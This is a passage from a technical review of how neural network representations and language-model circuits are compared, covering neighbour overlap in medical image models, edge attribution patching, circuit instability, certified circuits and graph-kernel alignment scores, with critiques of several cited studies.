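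They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

$$S=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

For the five words in the previous section, model 1's tree has the links rose–oak, dog–wolf, oak–bee and bee–dog. Model 2's tree has the links rose–oak, dog–wolf, oak–wolf and bee–rose. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5. For unrelated models the expected score is $2/n$, which is 0.4 with five words but only about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

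All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. When You and colleagues also required shared links to have similar lengths, the tree score and neighbour overlap fell at about the same rate. They conclude that models converge at both scales on which inputs belong together, but much less on the distances between them.

However, the spanning tree is less global than it sounds. When all the distances differ, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, when each is the other's nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of the tree. It is therefore unsurprising that the tree score and neighbour overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. Comparing only the remaining links, which join separate clusters,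 would better test whether the tree captures global structure.

This reply and Shi and colleagues' result with fixed layers suggest that the trend is not only a measurement artefact. But neither re-establishes the strong form of the claim, that models come to share distances as well as neighbours.

### Eighteen medical models and an untrained network

Shuffling the inputs is a lenient baseline when both models receive the same images. Even an untrained network gives similar activations to images with similar pixels, so it will share some neighbours with a trained one. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues therefore compared 18 public models with a transformer with random weights in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). The images were chest X-rays, tissue samples, skin photographs taken through a magnifier, photographs of the retina, and mammograms.

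On 2,500 chest X-rays with ten neighbours each, two public models had an average overlap of 0.091. Their overlap with the random, untrained network was 0.036, and chance would give 0.004. The public models' overlap with each other was therefore about 23 times the chance level, but only 2.5 times their overlap with the untrained network. For the other kinds of image, the average overlap between public models ranged from 0.091 for mammograms to 0.300 for tissue samples.

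The models agree more than an untrained network by some measures but not by others. The table gives the number of kinds of image for which the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Measure | Kinds of image, out of five |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 5 |
| Neighbour overlap | 4 |
| RSA | 4 |
| CKA with similarities that fall off with distance | 3 |
| Procrustes distance | 1 |

Procrustes may have done badly because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not subtract the average activations before using it. Untrained networks often give nearly the same output for every image. Rotating such a representation onto another model's average can leave a smaller distance than the one between two trained models whose outputs vary more across images. Whatever the reason, relying on a single score would have been risky, because linear CKA indicated convergence in all five kinds of image and Procrustes in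 only one.

The random network also showed some agreement with a text model. When a trained image model received an X-ray and the text model received the radiologist's report, the overlap was 0.013. Replacing the image model with the random network still gave 0.008, twice the chance level. Nearly half of the agreement above chance therefore did not depend on training the image model. Visible differences such as the angle of the X-ray may also affect the content of the report, so raw pixels could carry some of the signal. The same test would be worth running on the 1,024 captioned images of Huh and colleagues.

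Shared training recipes or starting weights explain some of the remaining agreement, since the two most similar models in every kind of image had one or the other in common. Larger models agreed more with the others on chest X-rays (correlation 0.575), as the hypothesis predicts. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues controlled for the width of the representation, the correlation fell to 0.274 and was no longer significant. Width and size were so strongly correlated (0.902) that their effects are hard to separate with only 18 models.

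### Why models trained on labels agree least

The public models differ in too many ways to show what causes agreement, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 101 models. The main comparison on chest X-rays used five training objectives with the same images and starting weights. One objective, label supervision, was to predict 13 medical findings. The other four were to fill in hidden patches of an image, to match the output of a slowly changing copy of the model, to recognize two altered versions of one image, and to match an image to its report.

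The table shows the neighbour overlap between two models that differed only in their seed.

| Training images and model | Label supervision | Other objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, small model | 0.062 | 0.411–0.653 |
| Chest X-rays, larger model | 0.068 | 0.419–0.587 |
| Chest X-rays, second training recipe, small model | 0.100 | 0.668–0.802 |
| Tissue samples, small model | 0.273 | 0.450–0.603 |
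| Tissue samples, larger model | 0.360 | 0.371–0.468 |

In the first three rows, two label-supervised models shared at most one of an image's ten nearest neighbours, while the others shared at least four. The last row is inconclusive because, for some objectives, changing the seed made more difference than changing the objective. With three seeds per objective, one unusual model is enough to cause this.

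Models that learned to match X-rays to reports also learned from clinicians, yet they were among the most consistent, so medical information as such doesn't make models diverge. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that predicting 13 findings constrains only the directions in the representation that separate those findings. The other objectives constrain where every image lies relative to other images, or require enough detail to reconstruct it. They did not test this explanation in the medical models, but it is consistent with their small simulation, in which networks that reconstructed their input agreed more than networks that predicted a label. Similarly, in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, hidden layers could carry irrelevant parts of the input without affecting the output.

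The shared starting weights could have made the models more alike, but every trained model shared fewer neighbours with its starting point than with other seeds of its own objective. The researchers also trained one model per objective from random weights. Models that used either kind of matching between images or reports, or that filled in patches, still most resembled models trained with the same objective, but the label-supervised and self-copying models did not. The evidence for the effect of the objective also comes from neighbour overlap and a closely related score. CKA, RSA and Procrustes might not show the same effect, since they ranked the public models differently.

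Models with low overlap could still perform well. AUROC, a standard score for medical classifiers, is the probability that a model ranks a random image with a finding above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On chest X-rays, the small label-supervised models averaged 0.797, second to the models trained on reports, which averaged 0.825. The models that learned to recognize altered versions of an image overlapped with each other nearly ten times as much as the small label-supervised models did, but scored 0.734.

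Models whose neighbour graphs differ can also contain much the same usable information, which a linear map can recover, as with the two toy networks related by the matrix $A$. Using the 18 public models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers on one model's representation of chest X-rays, then applied them to another model's representation through a linear map from the second to the first. They fitted the map on X-rays without labels. With 4,096 X-rays for the map, the classifiers kept an average of 98.7% of their AUROC, and with 25,000 they lost nothing on average. Without a map, they performed at chance.

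## Comparing language-model circuits by their shared edges

Neighbour graphs show which inputs a model treats as similar. Researchers trace circuits to look for the parts of the model that produce a particular answer. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. The residual stream lets each node influence any node in a later layer, and every such pair is a possible edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,467 possible edges in Pythia-160M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B. A circuit contains only the few edges that matter for one behaviour.

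### Edge attribution patching

A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Researchers also write a corrupted prompt in which Anna gives the ball, which makes "Tom" the right answer. They measure performance as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom", before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

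Activation patching measures an edge's effect directly. It runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the signal along that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If performance drops, the edge matters. The automated method ACDC tests each edge this way and removes those whose replacement barely changes the output. This is slow because every edge needs its own run.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching. If $L$ is the performance measure, and an edge carries the signal $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in performance is

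$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

One run on each prompt gives all the signals, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For each edge, the method averages the size of the estimate over many pairs of prompts, and it keeps the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

A straight line can be a poor approximation. Suppose an edge carries 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and performance is the ReLU of that number. Replacing the signal lowers performance from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The gradient at the original signal is 1, so the estimate is (−1 − 1) × 1 = −2, twice the true effect. Syed and colleagues found similar errors in a small model that completes Python documentation, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. The method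 still recovered circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and did so better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

A popular refinement, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so the average is 0.5, which gives the correct change of −1.

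Researchers check a finished circuit by running the model with the original signals on the circuit's edges and corrupted signals on all other edges. If the model still behaves as before, the circuit is faithful.

### Relevance propagation and attribution graphs

Layer-wise relevance propagation is another way to score edges. It works backwards from the network's output. In its simplest form, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, their edges get scores of 0.75 and 0.25. In *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023) kept the top 1% of edges for each image given to a classifier. They used statistics of the resulting graphs, such as the number of edges at each node, to recognize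 adversarial images.

The nodes of an attribution graph are learned features instead of heads and blocks. The features come from transcoders, which are small networks that represent a model's activity with a dictionary of features, as sparse autoencoders do. An edge's weight is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one. Features are often easier to interpret than whole MLP blocks, but each model has its own dictionary, so comparing two models requires matching their features.

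### The overlap of two six-edge circuits

Suppose a small transformer has heads A and B in its first layer, and head C and an MLP block M in its second. Two circuits have six edges each.

| Edge | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to A | Yes | Yes |
| Input to B | Yes | Yes |
| A to C | Yes | No |
| B to M | Yes | No |
| A to M | No | Yes |
| B to C | No | Yes |
| C to output | Yes | Yes |
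| M to output | Yes | Yes |

The two circuits have eight distinct edges between them and share four, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. But they have no complete path in common, because A's result reaches the output through C in circuit 1 and through M in circuit 2. If we compare nodes instead of edges, the overlap is 1, because both circuits use every component.

The sizes of the circuits also limit the score. A 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 300-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.33 with it. The overlap expected by chance also depends on size. For two random circuits that each keep a share $p$ of all possible edges, it is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for $p=0.1$ and 0.01 for $p=0.02$.

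These comparisons assume that edges in one model correspond to edges in the other. This is roughly true of a model and a further-trained copy of it. For models trained from different seeds, one must first match the attention heads, and this matching works least well in the middle layers. Graph kernels avoid the matching by comparing patterns of connections.

### Circuits across training and model size

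*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of circuits. The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The four tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, making a verb agree with its subject, and IOI.

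Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training, and the heads known to support the tasks appeared at about the same time. For example, name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in IOI, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", lost that ability late in training, just as a head in another layer was gaining it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

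Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps of the IOI circuit to find out whether the method of solving the task had also changed. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from it, and the name movers then copy the remaining name. For each step, they disabled the heads expected to perform it and divided the effect by that of disabling every head that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable across checkpoints and were also high in the larger models, though Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used.

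This is good evidence that the main steps persist when the heads performing them change. But the researchers tested this only for IOI and looked for steps already known from GPT-2. With a ratio of 50%, the models may also compute the answer in other ways, which could differ between checkpoints or model sizes.

Tigges and colleagues also computed the Jaccard overlap between the nodes in each checkpoint's circuit and those in earlier checkpoints' circuits. The overlap was higher and steadier in larger models, although the pronoun circuits sometimes changed considerably late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits, which may explain part of the trend. Replacing one node in a circuit of ten lowers the overlap to 0.82, while replacing one in a hundred lowers it only to 0.98. Node overlap could also miss rewiring like that in the six-edge example.

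### A language model and its diffusion-trained descendant

Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one with relatively little compute by continuing to train an autoregressive model. The new model inherits the original model's attention heads, so one can compare the two circuits edge by edge without first working out which heads correspond.

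In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 with its descendant Dream and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. They used IOI, the year task, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and infilling (supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a text). For each pair and task, they took 500 examples that both models solved and kept each model's 1,000 strongest edges by EAP-IG. They also computed each circuit's average layer, weighted by attribution.

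| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that two circuits share about 320 of the 1,000 edges in each, and 0.008 means they share about 16. Even the low figures are above chance. LLaMA-2 has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, which form roughly half a million pairs, so two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about two.

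Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves the old circuits for tasks that depend on the preceding text and reorganizes them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The average layers support this, since in both pairs the circuits for Countdown and infilling moved about ten layers earlier, while those for IOI moved slightly later. The overlaps support it less clearly, because between Qwen and Dream, infilling had a higher overlap than IOI, even though the infilling circuits are supposed to have been reorganized.

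The shared edges seem important. Disabling those shared by the IOI circuits cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. But edges that rank highly in both models are probably stronger than average, so it would have been fairer to disable unshared edges with similar attribution scores.

It is also hard to say whether 0.193 is low. That depends on how much two circuits from Qwen itself would overlap if one repeated the discovery with new examples, and on how much ordinary further training would change the circuits. Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts to get confidence intervals, which were fairly narrow, but they reported neither comparison. They describe the 1,000 edges as a summary of the strongest attributions, not as complete circuits.

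### The reported 52–82% similarity across model families

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports much higher overlaps between unrelated models, with 52% to 82% structural similarity between circuits for modular arithmetic across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The researchers built attribution graphs from transcoder features, used a graph neural network to search for circuits, and matched features between models by how strongly their activations correlated. They then measured similarity as the Jaccard overlap of the circuits' edges.

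| Models | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The claimed range does not match these results. For arithmetic, the overlaps are 0.68 to 0.73 between different model families and reach 0.82 between two sizes of Llama. The 0.52 figure appears only for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

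A more serious problem is that the reported overlaps are too high for the sizes of the circuits. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the overlap would be 3,412/8,923, or 0.38, but the reported value is 0.82. The circuits for factual questions have 4,891 and 9,234 edges, so their overlap could be at most 0.53, but the reported value is 0.74. Higher values are possible only if the matching counts several edges of the larger circuit as one, or if the comparison used different circuits.

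Chance correlations between features can also inflate the overlap. One could measure this effect by comparing circuits for different tasks, or by shuffling the features before matching, but Uddin and colleagues report no such baseline and no confidence intervals. They acknowledge that their graphs leave out attention heads and that the features fail to explain 15% to 20% of the variance in the activations. The 52–82% figure therefore can't be used as evidence that different model families learn the same circuit.

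### Repeating the discovery within one model

Before comparing circuits from two models, one should know how similar two circuits from the same model are. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a question about sampling error. An edge has a different effect on every prompt, and a circuit is supposed to reflect its average effect over all prompts of a certain kind,

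$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}\big[S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})\big],$$

where $S$ is the effect of edge $e$ for a prompt $x$ and its corrupted version. Researchers estimate this average from a limited set of prompts and then keep the edges above some cutoff. If many edges have averages close to the cutoff, small errors in the estimates decide which of them enter the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the year task. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement, so a typical new dataset contained about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. They repeated circuit discovery on every new dataset and computed the overlap between the resulting circuits. In other tests, they paraphrased the prompts, corrupted them differently, or changed settings such as using the median effect instead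 of the mean.

Nearly all of these changes produced quite different circuits, partly because the effects of edges varied widely from one prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues found this variation even when they computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small for IOI. Fast estimates such as edge attribution patching added further noise.

Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters for comparisons. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In their task, the model sees a sequence of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They built four versions of the task from words in different frequency bands, plus a control with mixed frequencies. For each of these five versions, they extracted three circuits per model, each from newly generated sequences. The last column of the table uses the formula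 $p/(2-p)$ from above.

| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 31% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and frequency band had an overlap of only 0.39, so just over half of one circuit's edges appeared in the other. Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap by 0.01 to 0.03 across the models. This drop is statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation between repeated extractions.

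### A stable core with replaceable edges

Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many of the five task versions they appeared in. Only 1% to 2% of the edges found for a single version recurred in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges found for all five versions. The edges shared by most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

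Edges found for only one band could also help on the other bands. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all versions, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where the edges were found. Adding random edges had almost no effect. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes, and that ACDC keeps different ones depending on small details of the examples. They call the resulting appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

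To check whether their procedure could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct tests confirmed that the two rules used different components, and their procedure then found that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words averaged 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but those found with common words averaged only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges of the circuits for common words. The gap did not appear in subject–verb agreement, where circuits with different edges again worked across frequency bands.

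They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides these differences. Some researchers select a circuit's components and then keep every outgoing connection from those components, not only the connections in the circuit. Testing circuits this way raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the six-edge example, it would make circuits 1 and 2 identical.

EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so the strongest ones may not connect into working paths. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. A list of the strongest edges, such as the one Kong and colleagues used, may therefore not form a working circuit.

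### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Instability makes circuits look more different than they are, while components that a model needs for every task make them look more similar. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

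Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average node overlap of 0.56. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the components, would have an overlap of about 0.05. They also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a relevance signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did.

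They also disabled each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on every task. On average, disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general work that almost any task requires, such as storing knowledge.

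Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and disabled the components found in one task's circuit but not the other's. Disabling the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits made of heads and blocks are consistent across examples of a task but reveal little about that particular task. Using smaller nodes removes most of the overlap between tasks, but the circuits then vary much more from example to example. When the nodes were individual neurons, disabling a task's own circuit hurt that task by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. However, the neurons shared by most examples of a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks.

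### Certified circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that survive repeated discovery. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee, which works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 0.6, and run the discovery method on what remains.
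2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component or edge if it appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits, for instance more than 95%.

The guarantee comes from counting the runs that a change to the data can affect. If someone replaces one example, the change matters only in the runs where that example survived deletion, which is 40% of them. A component with more than 95% of the votes must therefore keep at least 55%, still a majority. With two replacements, at least one of the changed examples survives in 64% of the runs, so the majority is no longer safe. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and voting threshold $\tau$, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that the guarantee covers is

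$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor,$$

which is 1 for these settings. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues reached values up to 59 by deleting a larger share of the examples.

The formula guarantees that a component keeps its majority under so few edits, but not that it stays above the 95% threshold. They therefore overstate the guarantee when they say that the certified circuit can't change. If a replacement example made the discovery method drop a certain edge whenever that example was present, the edge would appear in at most 60% of the runs, and the procedure would leave it out.

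Certified circuits in GPT-2 Small nevertheless matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on the year task. Many of the edges that EAP-IG selects are therefore unstable and unnecessary. This fits Makou and colleagues' finding of a stable core surrounded by replaceable edges, and it suggests comparing the cores of two circuits rather than all the edges that a single extraction returns.

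The guarantee covers only small edits to one dataset, not a new discovery method, a different way of corrupting the prompts, or a model trained from another seed. Anani and colleagues rediscovered circuits on substantially different data, but only in image classifiers, where certified circuits generally overlapped more with their rediscovered versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs.

### What low and high overlap justify

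Low overlap is evidence of a difference between two circuits only if it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated extractions from one model, with the same method and number of edges. Otherwise it may just be noise from the extraction. Even a reliable difference in edges can leave the circuits' function unchanged if the edges are interchangeable, so one also has to test whether each circuit works on the other's inputs.

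*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied this test to 136 pairs of circuits. Each pair came from two variants of the same task in the same model, such as IOI with two people and IOI with three. A transfer counted as successful if the first variant's circuit preserved the model's behaviour on the second variant about as well as the second variant's own circuit did.

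| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Here, overlap barely predicts whether both circuits transfer or only one does. The lower figure for complete failures is based on seven pairs. Overlap was more informative for closely related variants of a task in which Qwen2.5-7B had to say which object was in a particular box. Both overlap and transfer fell as the box positions grew further apart in the prompt. Overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. The circuit for the first position recovered 93% of the model's performance on its own prompts but only 27% on prompts about the eighth.

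These failures show that a model can use partly different circuits for one task. In Makou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing word frequency made no reliable difference to the computation. One could not have distinguished the two cases from the edge overlaps alone. The transfer test is harder to apply to separately trained models, because one must match their components before running a circuit from one model inside another.

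High overlap justifies claiming that two behaviours depend on many of the same parts if it exceeds the overlap for unrelated tasks. It does not show that the parts do the same thing in both cases. A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes, although a circuit found for either task alone failed on the other. Two circuits from similarly mixed datasets could therefore overlap heavily even though neither corresponds to a single method of solving a task.

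The same heads can also pass different information to one another. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt and identified the signals that made each head attend where it did. The circuits clustered by prompt format. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2 Small, while smaller changes of wording mattered most in Pythia-160M. The signals that heads received for finding the right name differed systematically between clusters. When given the same task in four languages, a model reused many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

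## Comparing circuits with graph kernels to predict accuracy on new kinds of data

Jaccard overlap treats a circuit as a list of separate edges, while a graph kernel compares the larger patterns that edges form. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used graph kernels to build the Circuit Alignment Score, which measures how much an image classifier uses the same circuits for different kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They aimed to predict the classifier's accuracy on a kind of image it wasn't trained on, such as sketches.

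### How a graph kernel works

Take the two six-edge circuits from the previous section, in which head A's result reaches the output through C in one circuit and through M in the other. A random walk kernel counts the walks, or routes along the edges, that two graphs share. Each circuit has six walks of one step, four of two steps and two of three steps. The circuits share four one-step walks and no longer ones, so the kernel value $K$ is 4. Dividing by each circuit's value with itself puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

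$$\kappa(G,H)=\frac{K(G,H)}{\sqrt{K(G,G)\,K(H,H)}}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{12\times12}}=0.33.$$

This value is lower than the Jaccard overlap of 0.5 because the circuits have no complete path in common. But if we erase the node names, the two circuits have the same shape, and the value rises to 1.

A treelet kernel counts small branching patterns instead of walks. Other kernels find the best matching between the parts of two graphs. *Deep Weisfeiler-Lehman Assignment Kernels via Multiple Kernel Learning* (Kriege, 2019) contrasts this with adding up the similarities of all pairs of parts, one from each graph. Suppose one graph has three red nodes and one blue node, and the other has one red and three blue. Two nodes have similarity 1 if their colours agree and 0 otherwise. Adding up all pairs gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The best one-to-one matching has only one red pair and one blue pair, for a total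 of 2.

A node's colour can describe its surroundings. *On Valid Optimal Assignment Kernels and Applications to Graph Classification* (2016) builds on a method that starts all nodes with the same colour, then in each round gives every node a new colour based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Nodes that still share a colour after several rounds have similar neighbourhoods.

Strictly, a kernel has to behave like a dot product between two lists of features, which also guarantees that its normalized value never exceeds 1. *Graph Kernels* (2020) notes that the best matching does not always meet this condition. It does for some ways of scoring pairs of nodes, including the colour method.

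### One circuit per class and domain

Researchers call each kind of image a domain. Banerjee and colleagues extract a circuit for every class in every training domain, then use a kernel to compare each class's circuit in one domain with each class's circuit in another. Suppose the results for photographs and paintings are as follows:

| | Dog, paintings | Horse, paintings | Guitar, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
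| Dog, photographs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Guitar, photographs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If $S_{ij}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$, and there are $c$ classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the rest:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}.$$

Here the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The score falls if a class's circuit changes between domains, which lowers the diagonal, or if the circuits of different classes become alike, which raises the other entries. It also depends on the position of the entries, so if the 0.9 and the 0.2 to its right swap places, the score drops to 0.25 even though the average of the whole table stays at 0.4.

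A network's overall score is the average over all pairs of training domains. Unlike the earlier scores, it compares a network only with itself, so two networks can both score 0.6 without having similar circuits or giving similar answers.

### The extraction needs labelled images

Banerjee and colleagues ask whether one can predict accuracy on new domains "from a trained model's weights alone". Their own method needs much more than the weights:

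1. Take a network pretrained on ImageNet, freeze its weights and insert small trainable layers, called adapters, at three places. Train the adapters and a new final layer on labelled images from the training domains.
2. For each class and domain, set one adapter unit at a time to zero and measure how far the output for the correct class falls, averaged over images of that class. Keep the units with the largest effects, 30 per layer on the main benchmark.
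3. Set each of these units to zero again and measure how the average activations of the chosen units in the next layer change. Draw an edge wherever the change exceeds 0.0001.

In vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads, which the method tests in the same way.

The score therefore needs no images from the new domain, which is an advantage over many competing methods. But it needs labelled images from at least two other domains, and someone who had only a finished classifier's weights couldn't compute it. Banerjee and colleagues partly acknowledge this. Their results table lists the method as using source data, and they describe it as "heavier than purely weights-only" predictors because of the adapter training.

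### The argument against comparing activations

Banerjee and colleagues argue that CKA and similar scores can't predict accuracy on new kinds of data because they compare activations, not the paths through the network that produce them. In their proof, they take one network and construct another that computes through different units but has the same final-layer activations on every training image. Any score based on those activations must be the same for both networks. Yet the second network may depend on units that fail on a new domain, so the score can't distinguish the robust network from the fragile one.

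Such pairs of networks can exist, but the proof is narrower than it seems because it assumes that the score uses only the final hidden layer. CKA can compare any layers, and a different computation will often change the activations in an earlier layer. CKA would still miss a change that only reorders or rotates the units in each layer.

The kernels in this experiment have a similar limitation. They describe a node by its importance and not by which unit it is, so a circuit that moves to other units with the same importance and wiring still gets a similarity of 1. In the convolutional networks, the circuits also contain only adapter units, so a change of route inside the frozen part of the network may not affect the similarity.

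Circuits from the training domains can't reveal everything about a new domain either. Suppose a unit outputs zero on all photographs, paintings and cartoons, but activates on sketches and makes the network's answer wrong. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing on the training images, so no circuit found on them includes it. Activations have the same weakness, as the proof shows.

A change of route may also be harmless. Makou and colleagues could swap internal representations between their word-frequency bands, although the circuits had different edges. Banerjee and colleagues treat redundant rerouting as harmless when they prove that a perfectly accurate network has stable circuits. In the argument against CKA, however, a good score has to detect such rerouting.

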